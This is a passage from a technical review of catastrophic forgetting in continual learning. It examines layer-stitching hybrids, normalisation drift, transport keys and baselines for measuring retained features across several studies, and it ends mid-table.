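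Features for legs and fur may survive the update intact but only help distinguish a horse from a bus, not from a sheep. LwF and replay avoid much of this problem because the network keeps training on old classes alongside new ones. For LwF, this depends on old objects appearing in the new photographs. When Kalb and Beyerer removed those objects, LwF's old-class score fell from 44.4% to 35.9%.

Confusion between old and new classes explains only part of the gap to joint training. EWC and MAS also limited what the network could learn. On the new classes, it scored only 10.1% with EWC and 12.9% with MAS, against 47.6% with joint training. Kalb and Beyerer did not report results from retraining a decoder on the old network's encoder, which would have shown how much of the gap existed before the update. They also started every method from the same random weights, so small differences between the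 methods may not recur in other runs.

### New weather and the earliest layers

*Principles of Forgetting in Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation in Adverse Weather Conditions* (2023) changed the images between tasks but kept the same 19 classes. Task A was Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes photographed by day in dry weather. Task B was a set of street scenes at night or in rain, snow or fog. In this setup, called domain-incremental learning, one head serves both tasks and every label keeps its meaning.

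DeepLabV3+, the main network, scored 72.0% on Cityscapes before the update. Its score was 45.9% after training on night scenes, 44.0% after fog, 42.2% after snow and 38.8% after rain. Training on night scenes lowered the score least, although the old network had handled those scenes worst, at 10.5%. Kalb and Beyerer compared the photographs and found that the night scenes most resembled Cityscapes in fine detail, while the rain, snow and fog scenes were noticeably brighter.

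The profile was nearly the reverse of the one for new classes. Hybrids did badly at the earliest cuts, especially after training on snow or fog. The score rose substantially just after the first residual block, then declined more gradually further into the encoder.

### How a score can fall and then rise

The rise can occur because the layers of the updated network changed together, and one layer's change can offset another's. This can happen even though every later layer works from activations that have already drifted.

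Suppose the old first layer outputs 1 for road and 3 for pavement. The second layer subtracts 2, and the rest of the network classifies a negative number as road and a positive one as pavement. After the update, the first layer outputs 4 and 6, and the second subtracts 5. A direct stitch after the first layer sends 4 and 6 into the old second layer, which returns 2 and 4, so the hybrid labels everything pavement. A direct stitch after the second layer passes on −1 and 1, the same values as before the update, so the hybrid labels both surfaces correctly.

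*Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) gives a general form of this argument. Let $F$ be a layer of the old network and $F'$ the same layer after the update, and let $h$ and $h'$ be the activations that reach it in the two networks. The change in its output splits into two parts:

$$F'(h') - F(h) = \underbrace{F(h') - F(h)}_{\text{effect of the changed input}} + \underbrace{F'(h') - F(h')}_{\text{effect of the changed layer}}.$$

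In the road example, the first part is +3 and the second is −3, so they cancel. In other networks, they might cancel only partly or reinforce each other. The profile also fits a different explanation that Kalb and Beyerer suggest, that the rise occurs because features become more abstract after the first block and are therefore more useful to the old network.

Either way, the rise shows that the drifted activations at the previous cut still held usable information, despite the earlier hybrid's low score. The later hybrid computes its answers from those same activations, so whatever it gets right must have been recoverable from them. A good score at one cut is therefore evidence that the information was also recoverable at every shallower cut.

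The paper on representation drift warns that the difference between neighbouring points on such a curve is not the causal contribution of the layer between them. Kalb and Beyerer tested whether drift in the first layers was enough to explain the forgetting by freezing the network up to its first residual block while it trained on rain. This did not prevent the forgetting. The loss on Cityscapes hardly moved, going from 33.2 to 33.5 points, and new hybrids showed that the drift had shifted to later layers. Freezing most of the encoder cut the loss to 12.9 points, but mIoU on rain dropped from 57.8% to 47.0%. The network had to change some of its layers to adapt to rain, and it changed the early ones when they were not frozen.

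The same caution applies to layer 18 in the earlier study, because swapping that layer shows its effect only when updated layers come before it and old layers after it. The evidence that the background labels caused the break is stronger, because a separate intervention, changing the loss, removed the break.

### Normalisation statistics from the wrong images

Part of the forgetting in the weather study came from numbers that the network stores alongside its weights. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which put each channel on a standard scale:

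$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are weights the network learns. During training, the layer computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the current batch of images and keeps a running average of each. At test time it uses the running averages. After training on fog, those averages reflect foggy streets, but the network also uses them on images of clear streets.

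For example, suppose a channel takes the values 8 and 12 on two parts of a Cityscapes photograph, with a stored mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the layer outputs −1 and 1. If training on foggy images moves the stored mean to 16, the same values become −4 and −2. A ReLU then turns both into zero, so the channel no longer distinguishes the two parts, although no weight has changed.

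To measure this effect, Kalb and Beyerer passed images from both tasks through each updated network and recomputed its averages without changing any weights. The network trained on rain regained 19.4 points of Cityscapes mIoU, or 58% of what it had lost. The network trained on night images regained about half of its loss, the one trained on snow 31%, and the one trained on fog a fifth. Recomputing the averages of one layer at a time showed that the first batch-normalisation layer mattered most.

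This part of the forgetting is only apparent, because the weights can still perform the old task once the averages are corrected. It also makes a hybrid's results harder to interpret. The updated early layers bring their stored averages with them, so a direct stitch can fail because those averages are wrong. If the cut comes straight after a normalisation layer, and only that layer's averages are wrong, a stitching layer with one scale and one offset per channel can correct the error exactly. If the cut comes after the ReLU, no stitching layer can recover the distinction lost to the zeros in the example, but restoring the right averages would. A researcher who doesn't check the averages could mistake this error for lost features.

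Normalisation can hide information even when it stores no averages. In the language model that Palit and colleagues studied, training on new facts pushed the activations for all the old facts in the same direction. The model's normalisation fixes the length of each activation vector, so as the shared part grew, the part that distinguished one fact from another shrank until it was negligible. Removing the component of the update that acted on the shared direction almost entirely restored recall of the old facts.

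In the weather study, the averages went stale partly because the first layer's outputs depended heavily on colour and brightness. Kalb and Beyerer therefore tried to make the features learned on Cityscapes more general. They started with an encoder pre-trained with DINO, a method that learns from unlabelled photographs. They then randomly altered the training images (augmentation) when training on Cityscapes. Finally, they replaced batch normalisation with continual normalisation, which first standardises groups of channels within each image and so leaves less for the stored averages to correct. The table shows the points of mIoU lost on Cityscapes as they added each measure.

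| Task B | Plain fine-tuning | With pre-training | Augmentation added | Continual normalisation added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 26.1 | 18.7 | 13.5 | 9.1 |
| Rain | 33.2 | 23.4 | 8.2 | 8.0 |
| Snow | 29.8 | 27.1 | 13.1 | 10.5 |
| Fog | 28.0 | 19.6 | 11.7 | 7.3 |

The average loss across the four conditions fell from 29.3 points to 8.7, without any Cityscapes images during the update. The hybrids suggest that the measures work at different depths. Pre-training mainly improved the scores after the first block, while augmentation and continual normalisation also reduced the drift before it. Networks trained with augmentation alone gained little or nothing from recomputing their averages, as expected if their first layers had learned to ignore colour and brightness. Replay, which does use old images, still did better, with losses of 5.6 points for night and 2.9 for rain.

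*Class Incremental Learning with Task-Specific Batch Normalization and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) gives each task its own batch-normalisation parameters. Some networks don't use stored averages. One is SegFormer, a transformer with a different kind of normalisation. After training on rain, it lost 11.1 points and DeepLabV3+ lost 22.5, with both pre-trained on labelled photographs. However, the normalisation may not be the main reason for the smaller loss. Kalb, Ahuja and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Architectures on Continual Semantic Segmentation*, attribute the stability of transformers to more general features that hold up when the images change.

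### Why the two profiles differ

The simplest explanation is that an update changes the network most where the old computation no longer fits the new data. When the new photographs look like the old ones but the labels change, the early features remain useful, and training reduces the error by changing how the layers near the output map those features to labels. When the labels stay the same but the scenes are brighter or darker, the mismatch begins at the input, so the first layers adapt.

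Kalb found the same contrast using ERFNet in both settings, so the two studies' different main networks can't explain it. After training on new classes, hybrids cut anywhere in the first eight layers worked as well as the old network. After training on night scenes, nearly all the drift occurred in those layers. Recomputing the normalisation averages improved the network trained on night scenes by 10.1 points but did not improve the one trained on new classes.

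Later work suggests that drift near the output doesn't depend on a changed background. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) trained image classifiers on 20 groups of ImageNet classes, one group at a time, with no background class. They replaced batch normalisation so that stale averages could not distort the measurements, and they compared activations directly instead of building hybrids. Later layers still changed faster than early ones, in line with earlier image-classification work that used similarity scores and probes.

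Si and Qin also found that when a network was trained with replay, its accuracy on the first task stayed high even as that task's activations moved further from their original values with each new task. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) uses the term "representational drift" only for changes of this kind, which leave performance intact. A direct stitch might fail on such a network even though the network has forgotten nothing. When Si and Qin penalised movement in the first task's activations to prevent the drift, the network learned later tasks less well.

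Where the drift occurs also affects which remedies work. LwF constrains only the network's outputs. In Kalb's ERFNet experiments, it reduced the loss on the old task from 51.3 to 12.4 points when the update added classes, but only from 31.3 to 28.2 when the update changed day to night. Many real updates bring new classes and new conditions together. Kalb expects such updates to cause drift at both ends of the network, but tested the two kinds of change only separately.

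## Can a small correction between layers bring the old task back?

Kalb and Beyerer used hybrids to find where an update had changed a network, while Chaudhury tried to reverse the change. *Forgetting is Not Erasure* argues that much apparent forgetting comes from a mismatch between one stage of a network and the next. Chaudhury calls this mismatch interface drift and contrasts it with erasure, the loss of the features themselves.

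If interface drift caused the forgetting, a small correction at the join should restore most of the lost accuracy. Despite the paper's title, Chaudhury claims only that drift accounts for a significant portion of forgetting, so some of the loss may be real.

### How a transport key works

Chaudhury's correction, the transport key, is a stitching layer fitted for one old task. Chaudhury estimates it from paired activations on a small set of anchor examples and leaves the old late layers and the Task A head unchanged.

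A per-channel key has one scale and one offset for each channel, while a cross-channel key can also combine channels. Chaudhury only outlines both, so anyone repeating the work would have to guess the fitting rule and any limits on how channels are combined.

The keys are so small that they can hardly have learned Task A by themselves. A per-channel key can't detect anything that the updated early layers don't already detect. Chaudhury adds that recovery levels off after a small, balanced set of anchor images, whereas a key that was relearning the task should keep improving with more examples.

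That second point is weaker than it looks. Each image supplies activations at many positions, so a correction with so few adjustable numbers would quickly settle on the best-fitting values even if those values were useless. The accuracy at which the curve levels off is more informative than how quickly it gets there.

### Recovery in four experiments

Chaudhury tested the keys on the split CIFAR-100 network, on a sequence of three tasks, on a network that learned CIFAR-10 and then SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and on a small vision transformer. The table gives accuracy on the first task, in per cent.

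| Experiment | Before the update | After the update | Hybrid with key | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-100 | 75.0 | 39.2 | 72.1 | 92 |
| Three tasks | 73.5 | 33.7 | 67.4 | 85 |
| CIFAR-10, then SVHN | 87.7 | 15.4 | 75.2 | 83 |
| Small vision transformer | 59.0 | 31.5 | 54.2 | 83 |

In split CIFAR-100, the update lowered the network's accuracy by 75.0 − 39.2 = 35.8 points. The hybrid regained 72.1 − 39.2 = 32.9 points, about 92% of the loss. The recovery looks most dramatic in the SVHN case, where, after learning house numbers, the network classified CIFAR-10 photographs barely better than the 10% expected from guessing, but the hybrid got three quarters of them right.

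Recovery is highest for early cuts and falls as the cut moves deeper into the network. In split CIFAR-100, the recovery rate falls from 92% after the first stage to 71% after the second, 50% after the third and −1.7% after the last. (For the third stage, the rate calculated from the printed accuracies is 20%, not 50%.) In the transformer, it falls from 83% after the first block to 68% after the second, 42% after the third and zero after the fourth.

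Chaudhury's explanation is that early layers compute general features, which later training largely preserves, while late layers are more task-specific and change more. This fits what Kalb and Beyerer found when they added new classes. But a shallow cut also leaves most of the old network in place, so part of the slope would appear whatever the update had done.

The 92% came from a hybrid in which the saved copy supplies everything after the first stage. It is evidence that the updated network's first stage still provides what the old network needs, once each channel has the right scale and offset. It doesn't show that the later, more specialised Task A computation survives in the updated network. At the last cut, where the updated network supplies everything except the head, the key regained nothing.

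### How much of the recovery needs a key

A hybrid with a key differs from the updated network by having the key and the old late layers. A direct stitch differs only in its late layers, so the gap between the two hybrids measures what the key adds.

On split CIFAR-100, the direct stitch after the first stage scores 39.0%, slightly below the updated network's own 39.2%. Adding the per-channel key raises the score to 72.1%, so the key accounts for the whole recovery. The key helps less at deeper stages, adding about 18 points to the direct stitch after the third stage and lowering its score by 0.6 points after the last.

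The other experiments gave different results. In the transformer, the direct stitch after the first block scores 54.1%, and the key raises this to 54.2%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The updated first block still worked with the old later blocks with almost no correction. Chaudhury agrees and places the transformer's drift in its late blocks. The experiment helps locate the forgetting but provides no evidence that a key can repair it.

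The SVHN case falls in between. The direct stitch scores 61.9%, 46.5 points above the updated network. Adding a per-channel key raises that score by 8.6 points, and using a cross-channel key instead raises it by 13.3. Restoring the old late layers therefore accounts for more than three quarters of the accuracy that the best hybrid regained. Chaudhury notes that a key is most informative when the direct stitch fails and the hybrid with the key succeeds. Of these three experiments, only split CIFAR-100 clearly fits that description.

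The direct stitch's early failure is also most surprising in the CIFAR-100 experiment. The stitch kept only 52% of the old accuracy after the network trained on more of CIFAR-100, compared with 71% after it trained on SVHN. Yet both halves of CIFAR-100 contain small photographs of the same general kind, while SVHN's house numbers look quite unlike the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. When Kalb and Beyerer added new classes from the same photograph collection, hybrids with an early cut lost almost no accuracy.

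Part of the explanation may be that telling 50 classes apart depends on finer detail than telling ten apart. A high learning rate at the start of Task B could also have moved the early layers further than the new task required. Repeating the experiment with several random starts and learning rates would show whether such updates typically cause a large change of scale in the first stage or whether this network is unusual.

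### What happens when the key is wrong

An extra layer might improve a hybrid for reasons unrelated to Task A, perhaps by bringing the activations into a more suitable range. To check, Chaudhury ran two controls in the SVHN experiment with deliberately spoiled keys. One permutes the channels of a per-channel key, so the corrections are presumably applied to the wrong channels. The other breaks the pairing between old and updated activations before fitting a cross-channel key. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent.

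| Cut point | Per-channel key | Same key, channels permuted | Cross-channel key | Same key, pairing broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 | 70.5 | 33.2 | 75.2 | 53.6 |
| After stage 2 | 50.1 | 40.0 | 64.4 | 18.4 |

Every spoiled key does worse than the intact one, and Chaudhury concludes that recovery depends on correctly matching the old and updated activations. The stage 2 result supports this well. Breaking the pairing there drops the hybrid from 64.4% to 18.4%, close to the updated network's 15.4%, so the cross-channel key needs real pairs at that stage.

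The stage 1 results are harder to interpret. With broken pairing, the hybrid still scores 53.6%, regaining about half of the lost accuracy with a key that should contain no valid correspondence. This is possible because the direct stitch, which uses no key, already scores 61.9%. Both spoiled keys therefore made the hybrid worse, so comparing an intact key with a spoiled one exaggerates the intact key's benefit. The intact cross-channel key beats its spoiled version by 21.6 points but beats the direct stitch by only 13.3, and the 13.3-point gain is the measure of what the key contributes.

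How the pairs are broken also matters, and Chaudhury does not describe it. Suppose the key is an ordinary least-squares fit and the old activations are shuffled completely at random. The updated activations then carry no information about the old ones they are paired with, so the best fit always outputs the old network's average activations. The old late layers would receive the same values for every photograph and give the same answer each time, scoring 10% on ten equally common classes. A score of 53.6% is far above that, so either the shuffle left some of the correspondence intact, for instance by exchanging images only within a class, or the fitting rule favours keys that change the activations little. How strict the control is depends on which of these is true.

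Permuting the key at stage 2 causes a drop of only 10 points, which is similarly ambiguous. If every channel needed the same correction, permuting the corrections would change nothing. The small drop may mean that the fitted values varied little between channels at that depth, rather than that little correction was needed.

The controls would be more telling in split CIFAR-100, where the direct stitch fails and the key has to do all the work.

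### Rescaling and stale averages

The per-channel key in split CIFAR-100 may succeed only because it corrects for batch-normalisation averages that come from the wrong task, a problem that *Continual Normalization* (2022) calls the cross-task normalization effect.

Some evidence goes against this. *Architecture Matters in Continual Learning* (2022) reports that the averages in the first layer of an image network changed little across the tasks of split CIFAR-100. They changed more on permuted MNIST, where the pixels of handwritten digits are rearranged differently for each task, and batch normalisation made forgetting considerably worse there. But this comparison covers only the first layer of a different network. Deeper in a stage, averages can go out of date even when the images look alike, because the weights below them have changed.

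The transformer can't settle this, since its key added almost nothing. A direct test would recompute the averages on Task A images, using the method from *Principles of Forgetting in Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation in Adverse Weather Conditions*, and run the direct stitch again. Alternatively, one could train with normalisation that stores no averages, as Si and Qin did. Chaudhury's controls include neither test.

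If such a repair raised the direct stitch from 39.0% to around 72%, the features would still have survived, and the thesis about access would hold for the first stage. But the key would be unnecessary, and we would learn more about batch normalisation than about how networks store old tasks.

### Similar tests on other networks

All the results so far come from one technical report by a single author at a company. The networks are small, no sequence has more than three tasks, and Chaudhury doesn't report how much the results vary across repeated runs. A gain of 33 points is unlikely to be due to the choice of test images, but in another training run the network might drift in a way that rescaling can't correct. Nobody appears to have published a replication or a reply by early December 2026, but several groups have run related tests.

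Filus and colleagues came closest to testing this. They fitted a linear map from updated features to old ones at the last feature layer of ResNet-18, a standard residual network, then passed the translated features to a linear classifier trained on the old features. This is effectively a hybrid of the updated and old networks, with that classifier in place of the old head. In one experiment, the network learned five CIFAR-10 classes and then the other five, and plain fine-tuning cut its accuracy on the first five from 93.3% to 66.9%. Translating the features restored most of the old classifier's performance.

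Chaudhury's key regained nothing at the corresponding depth, probably in large part because it has far fewer adjustable numbers than the map Filus and colleagues used. For the 512 features at the end of ResNet-18, a full linear map with offsets has 262,656 adjustable numbers and a per-channel key has 1,024. Filus and colleagues also fitted their map to the whole training set for the old task, and their tasks had five or 20 classes, compared with Chaudhury's 50. So the failure of a per-channel key in the last stage of split CIFAR-100 may show only that the update had mixed the channels. However, the old features at that depth already separate the classes, so fitting a large map to them comes close to training a new classifier.

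Filus and colleagues found that the translation restored the original accuracy only in networks trained with LwF. In the other networks, it recovered less accuracy as the networks learned more tasks. This is relevant to Chaudhury's own worry that longer sequences of tasks could produce drift too complicated for a small key.

Another result from Si and Qin suggests why a linear map works so well. In their replay-trained image networks, the activations for each old image kept moving, but the pattern of similarities between images was much more stable. If all the distances and angles between those activations had stayed the same, an orthogonal map would have recovered the old ones exactly. They averaged over ten separately trained networks in each condition, so the pattern is less likely to be a quirk of one run. But replay had protected the old task in those networks, so we can't tell from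 them how orderly the drift is when forgetting is severe.

The evidence is mixed on whether a linear map is always enough. Filus and colleagues tried a three-layer nonlinear map, which usually did slightly worse than the linear one. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026) reports the opposite for a method that learns maps in both directions between old and new features without storing old images. Replacing its multilayer maps with linear ones lowered final accuracy by 3.5 to 4.2 points. Because the maps are part of the training method, a better map may improve the network itself as well as the translation between old and new features. The multilayer maps also have more parameters, and no one has yet tried a linear version of equal size.

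In *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, Trivedi and Melwani (2026) defend nearly the same thesis as Chaudhury with a different test. They trained ResNet-18 on ten tasks of ten CIFAR-100 classes each, with no protection for earlier tasks. Accuracy on the first task fell from 54.8% to zero. They then froze all the feature layers and trained a new linear head on labelled images from the first task. The new head reached 41.5% accuracy, 76% of the original.

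An accuracy of zero is worse than guessing among ten classes, which suggests that the network chose among all 100 classes with a single head that had become biased toward the recent ones. A new head limited to the first ten classes removes that bias, so part of the 76% recovery does not reflect surviving features. The first task's original accuracy is also uncertain, because Trivedi and Melwani report it as 54.8% in one table and 63.0% in another. If the higher figure is right, the new head recovered 66% of the original accuracy.

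Their results by depth resemble Chaudhury's. Linear probes on the first three of the network's four blocks did as well after the ten tasks as before, or slightly better, while a probe on the last block fell from 61.6% to 46.8%. But a probe on the first block alone reached 66.7%, well above the original network's accuracy on the task. The old network can't have been using the information the way this probe does, so Chaudhury's test, which reuses the old layers and head, is a stricter measure of what the network remembers.

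*Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks* (2026) reports an even wider gap between probe and performance, in a language model with eight billion weights. When only the output head was protected during training, accuracy on the first four tasks was zero by the time the model had learned the fifth. A new probe on the model's features still reached 86.3% accuracy on those four tasks. In another run, everything except the head was protected, and the model's own head scored 79.1% on the earlier tasks. Replacing that one layer with a head trained with protection raised accuracy to 85.1% on the same features, much as a direct stitch would.

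In the same work, a probe on the network after eight tasks reached 77.2% accuracy on the earlier ones. A probe on the pre-trained model, which had learned none of them, already reached 72.0%, so much of what looks like memory of a task may have been in the network before it trained on that task.

### Repairing the updated network itself

Chaudhury suggests that future systems could store a key for each old task instead of freezing weights or keeping old examples for replay. The hybrids fall well short of this, because they need the old late layers as well as the key. The best one in split CIFAR-100 uses all of the old network after the first stage, and storing that stage too would give 75.0% instead of 72.1%. Each further update would also change the early layers again and make the key outdated, and fitting a new one requires Task A images. Chaudhury describes the method as mainly a diagnostic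 and leaves recovery inside the updated network, without the old one, to future work. Chaudhury also warns that better recovery methods could restore abilities that a developer had removed on purpose.

Attempts to repair a network in place have had mixed results. Trivedi and Melwani tried adding back a multiple of the weight change associated with the old task. Accuracy stayed near chance whatever the multiple, and using the weight change from the wrong task did no worse. A network's later layers adapt to changes in its earlier layers, so moving all the weights partway back to their old values may not restore a working combination.

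*A Deafening Silence* (2026) gives a more detailed account of a failure in language models. The output layer holds a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), which the model uses to score that token as the next one. Further training moved many of these vectors in a shared direction. Removing some of that movement afterwards reversed at most 4.6% of the forgetting, and removing all of it damaged what the model had newly learned. Removing the movement earlier in training helped little, as the best recovery ranged only from 1.7% to 2.5% across six checkpoints.

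Splitting the movement into two parts showed why. The shared part mostly helped with the new material, and deleting it barely changed the amount of forgetting. The rest had been compensating for the drift, and deleting it made forgetting 1.6 to 2.4 times as bad. Changing the training settings to prevent the drift worked much better than any later edit.

In Palit and colleagues' biography experiments, a very similar edit restored the old facts by removing the update's effect on a shared direction. Whether such facts return without an edit depends on the new training data. When the new biographies overlapped with both old sets instead of only one, recall of both sets declined slowly and steadily, with no rebound to suggest that the facts were still stored but not recalled.

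## How much recovery would appear even if nothing had been retained?

Chaudhury's hybrids do best when the cut is early, but an early cut also leaves most of the old network in place. Such a hybrid would probably regain some accuracy even if the update had wiped out everything specific to Task A. To judge a recovery rate, we need to know what the hybrid would score if its early layers had never been trained on Task A.

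### The curve has to fall

Two points on a plot of recovery against depth are known in advance. A cut before the first layer leaves the old network intact, so recovery is 100%. A direct stitch just before a preserved Task A head gives the updated network itself, so recovery is 0%.

A curve with those ends must fall somewhere, whether Task B damaged every layer equally or only one, so a decline alone is weak evidence that late layers forget more than early ones. Its location is more informative. The break that Kalb and Beyerer found in the decoder was worth investigating because the score could have dropped anywhere.

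The 0% end holds only for a direct stitch in front of an unchanged head. A fitted map at that point can raise the score, as it did for Filus and colleagues. In the class-incremental case, restoring the old head can also raise it.

The early stages also hold a very small share of a typical image network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The standard ResNet-18 for CIFAR images has an initial convolution followed by four stages, with 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels, and about 11.2 million parameters below the head. The table shows how much of the network comes from the updated copy at each cut, counting the initial convolution as part of stage 1.

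| Cut after | Parameters from the updated network | Share of parameters below the head | Share of computation below the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 0.15 million | 1.3% | 28% |
| Stage 2 | 0.68 million | 6% | 52% |
| Stage 3 | 2.78 million | 25% | 76% |
| Stage 4 | 11.17 million | 100% | 100% |

The two shares differ because each new stage has twice as many channels. The number of weights in a convolution scales with the product of its input and output channels, so it roughly quadruples from one stage to the next. But each new stage also halves the height and width of the grid, so the network applies each weight at a quarter as many positions. The stages therefore require roughly equal amounts of computation.

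Chaudhury describes the CIFAR-100 network only as ResNet-style. If it has the standard proportions, nearly 99% of the parameters below the head in the best hybrid come from the old network. That figure overstates the old network's role, since the updated first stage does more than a quarter of the computation. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to forgetting. Ramasesh and colleagues varied the width of three kinds of image network, which changed the parameter count roughly tenfold, but the percentage drop in accuracy on the first task hardly changed.

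Neither the share of parameters nor the share of computation gives a usable baseline. If the damage were spread evenly over the parameters, hybrids cut after stages 1 and 2 might recover about 99% and 94% of the lost accuracy, which is more than Chaudhury's 92% and 71%. If it were spread evenly over the computation, the expected figures would be about 72% and 48%, and Chaudhury's results would be well above them. The lost accuracy need not be proportional to either share. A better baseline comes from putting different early layers into the same hybrid and measuring the recovery.

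### Early layers that never learned the task

Bansal and colleagues stitched together ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different labels, although they were not studying forgetting. The receiver was trained on the usual ten classes. One sender was trained only to tell animals from objects, and three others were trained on labels of which 10%, 50% or 100% were random. With a fitted stitching layer, the first half of the animal-or-object network worked as well in the receiver as the receiver's own layers, and so did the first halves of the networks trained with 10% or 50% random labels. The first half of the network trained on entirely random labels was not usable.

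The animal-or-object network had never learned to tell a cat from a dog, but the receiver could still do so using that network's early layers. In another test, the sender had learned from the CIFAR-10 photographs without labels, using a method called SimCLR. The hybrids' error rates were at most about 3 percentage points higher than the receiver's, even at late cuts.

The hybrid performed almost as well with untrained early layers as with trained ones when the cut came after the first few layers, but it did increasingly worse as the cut moved deeper. This is probably because a layer with random weights still passes on much of the image in a scrambled form that the fitted layer and the trained layers above it can use, but too little remains usable after many such layers.

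Early layers also need little data. When Bansal and colleagues cut the network after the first few layers, senders trained on 5,000, 10,000 or 25,000 images did about equally well. Differences appeared when they cut in the middle of the network.

All these trained senders had learned from photographs in the receiver's own collection. Lenc and Vedaldi's hybrids of scene and ImageNet networks involve a bigger change. The table gives their percentage error on ImageNet at every cut, including results for a sender trained on a mixture of both collections. The unmodified receiver's error was 43%.

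| Cut after layer | Sender trained on ImageNet | Sender trained on both | Sender trained on scenes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| 2 | 46 | 46 | 47 |
| 3 | 46 | 47 | 50 |
| 4 | 46 | 49 | 54 |
| 5 | 50 | 52 | 65 |

After the first layer, a sender that had never learned the ImageNet task scored as well as one that had, so no test at that cut could have detected a memory of ImageNet. After the fifth layer, the sender trained on both collections scored 13 points higher. It learned from the two mixed together, not one after the other, so the advantage reflects learning the ImageNet task with no later chance to forget it.

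The accuracy a hybrid can reach with unsuitable early layers depends partly on the stitching layer. In *Bridging Large Gaps in Neural Network Representations with Model Stitching*, Traft (2026) joined very low layers to very high ones, leaving out the layers in between. One hybrid fed the output of a ResNet-50's lower layers into the upper layers of Swin-Tiny, a transformer, and came close to the original networks' accuracy on ImageNet. Traft used nonlinear stitching layers for these joins, and they presumably did some of the processing that the omitted layers would have done.

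*Model Stitching* (2023) reports that convolutional stitching layers can join distant layers of small ResNets when the sender's layer is deeper than the receiver's. The sender has then already done all the processing that the receiver's input normally goes through, and more. A forgetting study normally cuts both networks at the same depth, so there is no such difference in depth, but the result is still a reason to keep the stitching layer simple.

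### Subtracting what Task B teaches

A forgetting study needs to compare the updated sender with one trained only on Task B. This control can learn features such as edges, textures and shapes from Task B, but it has nothing to retain from Task A. Its early layers are connected to the same late layers from the old network, at the same cut, using the same kind of stitching layer fitted to the same anchor examples. Any advantage the updated sender has over this control may reflect retention from Task A.

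The old network's own early layers set the upper limit. Writing $a$ for the Task A accuracy of the hybrid with each sender, the share of the possible advantage that survives the update is

$$\text{net retention} = \frac{a_{\text{updated}} - a_{\text{B-only}}}{a_{\text{old}} - a_{\text{B-only}}}.$$

Here is an example with invented numbers. The old network scores 0.75 on Task A, and the updated network, without stitching, scores 0.39. A hybrid with the updated early layers scores 0.72, so the ordinary recovery rate is

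$$\frac{0.72 - 0.39}{0.75 - 0.39} \approx 92\%.$$

Now suppose that the B-only sender scores 0.68 in the same hybrid. Then

$$\text{net retention} = \frac{0.72 - 0.68}{0.75 - 0.68} \approx 57\%.$$

The B-only sender's recovery rate is (0.68 − 0.39) / (0.75 − 0.39), or about 81%. Most of the apparent recovery would therefore have occurred with early layers that had never been trained on Task A. If the old sender reproduces the old network's accuracy, net retention is $(R - R_0)/(1 - R_0)$, where $R$ is the updated sender's recovery rate and $R_0$ is the B-only sender's. Statisticians use the same formula to correct agreement between two raters for chance.

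The next table keeps the recovery rate at 92% and changes only the invented score of the B-only sender.

| Accuracy with the B-only sender | Net retention |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 93% |
| 0.60 | 80% |
| 0.68 | 57% |
| 0.71 | 25% |
| 0.73 | −50% |

In the last row, the updated early layers do slightly worse on Task A than layers that never learned it, even though they were once trained on it. But the denominator is so small that the −50% is a difference of only one percentage point, which could easily be noise.

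The denominator is likely to be small at early cuts, where general features are enough. In the main example, raising the updated sender's score by one point would raise net retention from 57% to 71%. The B-only network also comes from a separate training run, which adds variation, so a study would need several runs of each sender. Even then, the test couldn't measure retention at a cut like Lenc and Vedaldi's first layer, where the B-only sender matches the old one.

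An updated network can have a net retention of zero and still have the features for Task A. It might have excellent fur detectors, for example, but training on Task B alone would have produced equally useful ones. The origin of the features matters for a claim that the network retained them, but someone who only wants Task A working again can rely on the ordinary recovery rate.

In Chaudhury's split CIFAR-100 experiment, the B-only sender might do very well, because the two tasks use similar photographs and the most successful cut comes after the first stage. When Task B is reading house numbers, training on it helps less with recognizing animals and vehicles, so a high score for the updated sender would be better evidence of retention. The comparison with a B-only sender is still necessary, because untrained layers also did well at early cuts in Bansal and colleagues' experiments.

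### Giving both senders a fair chance

Net retention can come out too high even when the two senders are fitted in the same way. A B-only network that starts from fresh random weights doesn't share the old network's channel order, so a direct stitch or a scale and offset per channel would fail even if the network had every necessary feature.

A stitching layer that can mix channels removes most of this disadvantage. Using one should have little downside in split CIFAR-100, where Chaudhury found that cross-channel keys were only marginally better than per-channel ones for the updated sender. Keeping the channels in their old places is also a kind of retention, but it concerns how the network arranges its features, not which features it has. Running the comparison with both kinds of map would show how much of the advantage comes from the arrangement and how much from the features themselves.

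If the old network began from pre-trained weights, the B-only network should begin from the same ones. Otherwise, everything the old network learned in pre-training would count as a memory of Task A. The language-model probes described earlier had the same problem.

The updated network has also trained for longer, because it learned two tasks instead of one. Bansal and colleagues found that more images and more training time produce better layers for a hybrid, so a sender trained only on Task B might do worse simply because it had less training. Training it on Task B for longer would equalise the number of steps but not the variety of images. A closer match would be a network trained first on an unrelated Task C, with as many classes and images as Task A, and then on Task B. The two networks would then differ mainly in whether they learned Task A or Task C first.

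### What the stitching layer contributes by itself

A B-only sender shows how much recovery Task B supplies, but a stitching layer fitted with labels can also add accuracy. To control for this, Mai and colleagues used a self-stitch, which joins a network to itself through the same kind of stitching layer. They fit the layer in the same way and on the same data, so any gain comes from the added layer and its training, not from a second network.

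Mai and colleagues' results show how much this can matter for two large vision models, DINOv2, which learned from photographs without labels, and SigLIP2, which learned from photographs with text. On a satellite-image task with 62 categories, a linear classifier scored 46.7% on the frozen DINOv2 and 53.5% on the frozen SigLIP2. The table gives accuracy after they added a stitching layer at four depths in these 24-layer models.

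| Cut after layer | DINOv2 joined to itself | SigLIP2 joined to itself | SigLIP2 into DINOv2 | DINOv2 into SigLIP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 41.5 | 50.5 | 53.8 | 55.8 |
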